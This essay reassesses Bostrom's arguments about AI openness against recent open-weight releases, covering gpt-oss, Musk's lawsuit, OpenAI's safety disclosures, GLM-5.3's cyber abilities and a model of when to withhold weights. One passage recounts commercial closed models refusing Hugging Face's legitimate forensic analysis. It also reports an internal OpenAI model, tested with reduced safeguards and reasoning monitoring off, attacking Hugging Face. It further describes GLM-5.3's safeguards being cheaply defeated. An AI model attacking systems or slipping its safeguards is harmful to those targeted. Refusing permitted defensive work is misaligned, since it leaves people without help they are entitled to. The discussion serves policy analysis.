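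OpenAI first tried to measure how dangerous the larger model could become in the wrong hands by retraining it, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that even these versions performed worse than o3, another of OpenAI's closed models, and stayed below the level that OpenAI's own rules classify as high risk. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the method. This is good evidence that the release added little danger at the time, but attackers may find better ways to retrain the model, and OpenAI cannot take the weights back.

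The release fell short of openness as Bostrom defined it, which centred on source code and science. The licence covers only the weights, according to the European Open Source AI Index. OpenAI published the models' architecture and some code for running them, but described the training data only in broad terms. Outsiders can therefore use and adapt the models without learning everything about how to build them. By Bostrom's race argument, that probably makes the release less worrying than full openness would be, but it does raise the problem of misuse, which he discussed much less. In July 2026, OpenAI signed an open letter supporting open weights.

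### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, later founded a competitor, xAI, and sued OpenAI in 2024. According to Fortune (2024), his lawsuit alleged that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft while still claiming to work for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI replied that its mission had never implied open-sourcing AGI, and it published the "Yup" email to show that Musk had understood this.

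The email partly supports OpenAI's reply. It shows that Musk accepted, within weeks of the launch, that OpenAI would eventually share less of its science. But Sutskever justified this to Musk by the danger of an unsafe AI, whereas his main reason for withholding GPT-4's details was competition. The email also does not show whether Musk would have accepted a licence for Microsoft as a way of making sure that everyone benefited.

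Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle what the founders had promised or whether OpenAI had broken that promise. OpenAI's early statements did not keep it sharing, although Bostrom had thought such commitments might.

### What OpenAI still discloses

Bostrom wanted developers to be open about safety methods, goals and governance even if they withheld their code. OpenAI has shared a good deal of safety work. It published a tool for detecting text written by GPT-2, and it released its software for testing models alongside GPT-4. When it released gpt-oss, it offered $500,000 in prizes to outsiders who found new safety problems and promised to publish a set of tests based on their findings. OpenAI also supports state laws that emphasise public reporting on tests for catastrophic risks and on safety incidents.

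OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to grade dangerous capabilities. According to its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a model graded "High" needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model graded "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further.

But a published rule can still be weak. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Gary Marcus, a critic quoted in Fortune (2025), took this to mean that none of the company's safety commitments were fixed. Bostrom hoped that openness about governance would reduce the pressure to compromise on safety. OpenAI instead disclosed that competition might lead it to lower its standards, which is the race dynamic he feared.

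Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, reported further problems that September. The framework was 17 months old and specified no safeguards for models graded Critical, although OpenAI had already given its Astra model that grade for hacking. OpenAI had said in August that it would update the framework. The group also examined the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed a lot about what had gone wrong, including that its monitoring of the models' written reasoning was not running during the tests. However, it realised that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

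OpenAI's goals are also public, though their wording has changed. Fortune (2026) reported that a tax filing released in November 2025 gives its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", without the word "safely" that appeared in every earlier filing. This may not mean much, because the 2018 Charter also left that word out of the mission and dealt with safety separately. The Charter's promise to stop competing and help a leading rival matters more to Bostrom's argument, because it could give developers less reason to race. The restructuring agreements require the company to adopt the Charter, but Not For Private Gain asked it to reaffirm the promise and explain how it would carry it out.

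OpenAI has been less open about governance. OpenAI (2025) says its board's Safety and Security Committee can delay the release of a model. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, but the public does not know when or why. OpenAI also has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security" matters and therefore need the committee's approval. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the non-profit's board who did not also sit on the board of the company that the non-profit is supposed to oversee.

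## How well does the paper's analysis fit open-weight models?

Bostrom's analysis of code, science and data does not transfer directly to trained weights, which his paper leaves out. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that the weights alone are enough to fine-tune a model (train it further for a new purpose), but rebuilding it requires its training code and data. Compared with full openness, releasing only the weights gives a competitor less help in building its next model, but anyone with suitable hardware can still use and alter the current one.

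Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. Once they are published, the developer can no longer fix a fault for every user at once or shut down an abuser's account, as it could with a closed model.

Bostrom came closest to this problem when he allowed exceptions to openness. He wrote that releasing the code for autonomous weapons seemed undesirable, though he had not heard anyone propose it. He thought basic research rarely needed such an exception because the same algorithms serve many purposes. A general-purpose model blurs the distinction between weapons code and basic research, since a model that drafts letters and corrects code may also be able to write the code for a cyberattack.

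### GLM-5.3 and the near-term verdict

Bostrom concluded that, from a near-term perspective, "pretty much any form of increased openness is desirable". He considered misuse, including cyberattacks and new tools for terrorists, but expected the benefits to outweigh it.

GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, is a difficult case for this verdict. In April, Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Trusted defenders got access first and used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic on 29 September, reported that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities but weak safeguards. Simple techniques defeated those safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts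 but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The report acknowledged that GLM-5.3 could also benefit defenders.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports more of Anthropic's figures. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 scored 4%, Mythos Preview 6%, and GLM-5.3's predecessor zero. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough that they could be due to chance. GLM-5.3 also spent a day working on a popular browser, with less than an hour of attention from a researcher, and combined several unknown bugs into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer. Vonk puts the cost of removing the model's safeguards at about $1,200.

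Anthropic has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells closed models. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) argues that open models probably undermine the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, is just as sceptical of those who favour open models. Nvidia, for instance, benefits when many customers train models and none is large enough to design its own chips.

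Some evidence from outside Anthropic points the same way. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the safeguards on the previous model, GLM-5.2, allowed it to help develop attacks. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, according to Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

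But Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model that was already five months old. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, while Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 completed 247, Baptista and Chen reported. Other strong open models may be much less dangerous. When US and UK government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, it did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The most capable closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off.

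Lambert, an AI researcher, had argued in early October that the alarm was excessive. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, with little sign that much had changed. He thought that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have accelerated existing trends in cybercrime without causing a disaster. Later that month, a flood of critical vulnerabilities was disclosed, which people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by his view but was nervous about it and conceded that "fine" understated the turbulence ahead. He also noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The makers of the Firefox website, for example, would still have had to get victims to visit it.

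Black October is weak evidence against open weights in particular, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and disclosing a flaw is not an attack. Nobody has measured whether GLM-5.3 has done more harm than good. Bostrom may therefore still be right to be optimistic about the overall balance, but "any form" of openness was too broad. A model that can build attacks, and whose safeguards anyone can cheaply remove, is closer to his weapons exception than to the basic research he had in mind.

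### An attack by a closed developer's model

The July attack on Hugging Face, the platform where developers share open models, did not come from an open-weight model. OpenAI traced it mainly to IM1, an internal research model that the company was testing with reduced safeguards.

An open-weight model did help with the response. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, recounts how Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The team first tried commercial closed models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. It then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company.

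This is one incident, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Commey adds that nobody compared the models under matched conditions, and that the case does not show releasing weights would have prevented the attack. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted self-hosted model ready for work the hosted models refuse.

### Whom does withholding delay?

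Commey uses a mathematical model to ask when a laboratory should withhold an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated attackers may still get an equivalent by stealing one, building one or downloading another developer's release. Defenders can find substitutes too, but a volunteer software maintainer may take longer to do so than a state agency.

In the model, attackers and defenders find a substitute at constant rates, λ<sub>S</sub> and λ<sub>D</sub>, so they wait an average of 1/λ<sub>S</sub> and 1/λ<sub>D</sub> years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e<sup>−λt</sup>. If the laboratory's model is worth *q* to that group, releasing it adds an expected *q*e<sup>−λt</sup> to what the group can do at that date.

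In Commey's baseline, attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and defenders take 1.43. After one year without a release, attackers have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and defenders have a 50% chance, so releasing a model that is equally useful to both adds more to the defenders' abilities. Commey's main result is that withholding a model gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. If attackers instead find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders at 1.5, a release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' abilities as to the defenders'.

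The main result does not by itself justify a release. Opportunists, such as amateur criminals, may have almost no other way to get the ability, so they gain nearly all of it when the weights become public. Commey therefore also counts their misuse, the wider benefits of access and the cost of being unable to recall the weights, and compares four policies:

- keeping the model behind controlled access;
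- giving it to selected defenders first and releasing it later;
- releasing the weights with safeguards;
- releasing them with minimal restrictions.

Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, a safeguarded release was best in 43.6% of cases, releasing to defenders first in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Controlled access did best when opportunistic misuse was severe and sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes. It was the best option in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. Safeguards were useful even though experts could remove them, because they deterred casual users.

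Commey chose the assumptions for illustration, so these percentages are not the odds that each policy is right. With wider ranges, a safeguarded release beat controlled access by only 33.4% to 32.3%.

Giving defenders early access helps only if they install protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do this at rate *μ*, the chance that they succeed within a window of *τ* years is

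*μ*/(*μ* + λ<sub>S</sub>) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ<sub>S</sub>)τ</sup>).

With Commey's baseline rates, *μ* = 2.5 and λ<sub>S</sub> = 0.95, a one-year window works about 70% of the time. The head start Anthropic gave defenders lasted about five months before a comparable open model arrived. If five months were the attackers' average wait, λ<sub>S</sub> would be 2.4, and even an unlimited window would work only about 51% of the time. One case cannot establish the rate, but it shows how another developer's release can cut short a window the first developer controls.

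The model starts after a laboratory has finished its AI, so it leaves out the race to build the next one. It is relevant to Bostrom's conclusion about the near term, but it does not address his main objection to openness.

### Do outsiders make AI safer?

Bostrom gave two reasons why safety research might gain more from outsiders than capabilities research does. The first was that developers can more easily fall into groupthink about safety, because they get frequent, objective feedback on whether a system works but much less on whether it is safe. He compared this to the debate over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, where epidemiologists could question the judgement of the flu researchers doing the work.

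The second reason was that safety is a public good. A company earns money from a more capable system but shares the benefits of preventing a disaster with everyone. Disinterested outsiders might therefore spend a larger share of their effort on safety than the company's staff would. If a laboratory is unusually altruistic, outsiders could instead dilute its focus on safety, but Bostrom warned that most laboratories would probably see themselves that way.

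Closed models limit what outsiders can study. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide by the AI safety group Concordia AI and Z.ai, that some research on how models work internally requires access to the models' weights.

Tests of "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, support the groupthink argument. Tse and colleagues report that researchers broke leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples. The methods had hidden the knowledge without removing it, which a test that only asked the model questions could have missed.

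In other studies, researchers filtered hazardous material out of the training data, then tried to restore the dangerous abilities by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted this far better than models made safer only after training, and filtering did not hurt their performance on unrelated tasks. However, filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies later, for example through a search tool.

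This supports Bostrom's claim that outsiders can help, though part of the benefit comes from solving a problem that open weights make worse. Researchers could do some of this work without a public release if laboratories gave them secure access to the weights. That would be closer to the partial openness Bostrom preferred. But researchers would need the laboratories' permission, which could discourage the independent criticism he valued.

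### Who gains power?

Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes it harder for one group to monopolise advanced AI, but he was unsure who would gain influence instead. If everyone has the same algorithms and compute is scarce, those who can afford the most compute have an advantage, so influence would roughly follow existing wealth and political power. If hardware is plentiful and only an idea is missing, openness could help a small group win.

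In a note, Bostrom models the value of working in a larger group. Suppose each researcher has key ideas at a rate *r* per year, and an AI requires *k* of these ideas. Over *y* years, a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e<sup>−ry</sup>. A group of *n* researchers who share their ideas finds it with probability *q* = 1 − e<sup>−rny</sup>. The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely as the lone researcher to find all *k* ideas.

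For example, suppose each researcher finds a given idea at a rate of 0.01 per year. Over five years, a lone researcher has a 4.9% chance of finding it, and a group of ten has a 39.3% chance. If the AI needs only one idea, the group is about 8 times as likely to succeed. If it needs three, the group has about a 6% chance and the lone researcher about 1 in 8,600, so the group is about 525 times as likely to succeed.

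Suppose two of the three ideas are already public. The group's advantage over a lone researcher falls back to about 8 to 1. Ten people working separately have a 39.3% chance that at least one of them finds the last idea, the same as the group. If they had to find all three ideas without sharing, the chance that any of them succeeded would be about 0.1%. Sharing ideas therefore makes a win by a very small team much more plausible, if that team has enough compute. Bostrom considered the model too simple to be realistic and used it only to illustrate this point.

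Open weights don't fit either scenario neatly, because they provide neither the ideas nor the compute needed to build the next model. The largest open-weight models can also be expensive to run. Commey notes that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and that its developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Artzi points out that volunteers can sustain ordinary open-source software with their labour, but somebody must pay for the hardware and energy to train each new model.

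Still, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to a Newsroom America (2026) article on the dispute over GLM-5.3. Published weights also partly answer Bostrom's complaint that a laboratory can go back on a promise of openness, because nobody can take back the copies that people already have. This permanence makes misuse hard to stop, but it also gives users some protection against a monopoly, though only while the older model remains useful.

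On the question of a singleton, however, Bostrom thought coordination might be easier if fewer actors had advanced AI at first. A singleton could be an arrangement under which many people's wishes shape the future, so someone can want effective global coordination and still oppose rule by a small group. He imagined that engineering a destructive microorganism might become cheap while protection remained extremely expensive. With enough independent actors, somebody would eventually release one, perhaps by accident. He asked whether cyberwarfare might favour attackers in the same way.

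Bostrom also worried about digital minds, meaning AI workers whose welfare might matter. Competing owners could keep copying them until each copy earned only enough to cover its running costs. If one country passed laws to protect them, production could move to another country.

Alexander is less worried about misuse of today's open models. In a 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, he argues that governments will react strongly after the first serious incident, well before hacking destroys the internet or biological attacks kill whole towns. He notes that the median number of deaths in the non-state bioterrorism incidents listed on Wikipedia is zero. He admits that AI might improve so fast that a very large attack becomes possible before a small one has given any warning. A ban also could not recall weights already downloaded, so his argument is strongest if the most dangerous models have not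 yet been released when governments act.

### Current positions on open weights

More than a hundred companies signed the July 2026 open letter in support of open weights, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Intel, Amazon, Meta and Hugging Face. Anthropic did not sign. It said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, and Amodei has said he does not support a ban. But Anthropic's condition would exclude a model like GLM-5.3, so in practice its position is far from the letter's. Alexander found that most AI safety organisations had stayed neutral.

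Özcan and colleagues want the openness of a model's release to depend on how dangerous the model is and how well its developers have shown it to be safe. Tse and colleagues propose three tiers. Developers would release low-risk models in full, restrict or stage the release of riskier ones, and suspend the release of any that cross a red line. Developers would judge an open-weight model by what a skilled person could make it do after removing its safeguards, and hold it to stricter limits than a closed model.

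Tiers still leave difficult choices. Tse and colleagues say that a release adds little risk if similar abilities are already cheap and easy to get, but that small increases can add up over successive releases. Their example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate before it published the weights. Z.ai helped write the guide, so it was assessing its own conduct. A staged release ends with the same public weights as an immediate one, so its value depends on what defenders accomplish in the meantime.

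The American and Chinese governments have both promoted open models, according to Commey. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models, and a Chinese plan from the same year calls for cross-border open-source communities. Neither government has much control over the other country's releases. American chip controls may make it harder for Chinese laboratories to train future models, but do not stop them from publishing finished ones. China regulates public AI services at home, but its rules give it no way to recall copies held abroad, so models already released would remain available even if Beijing restricted new releases.
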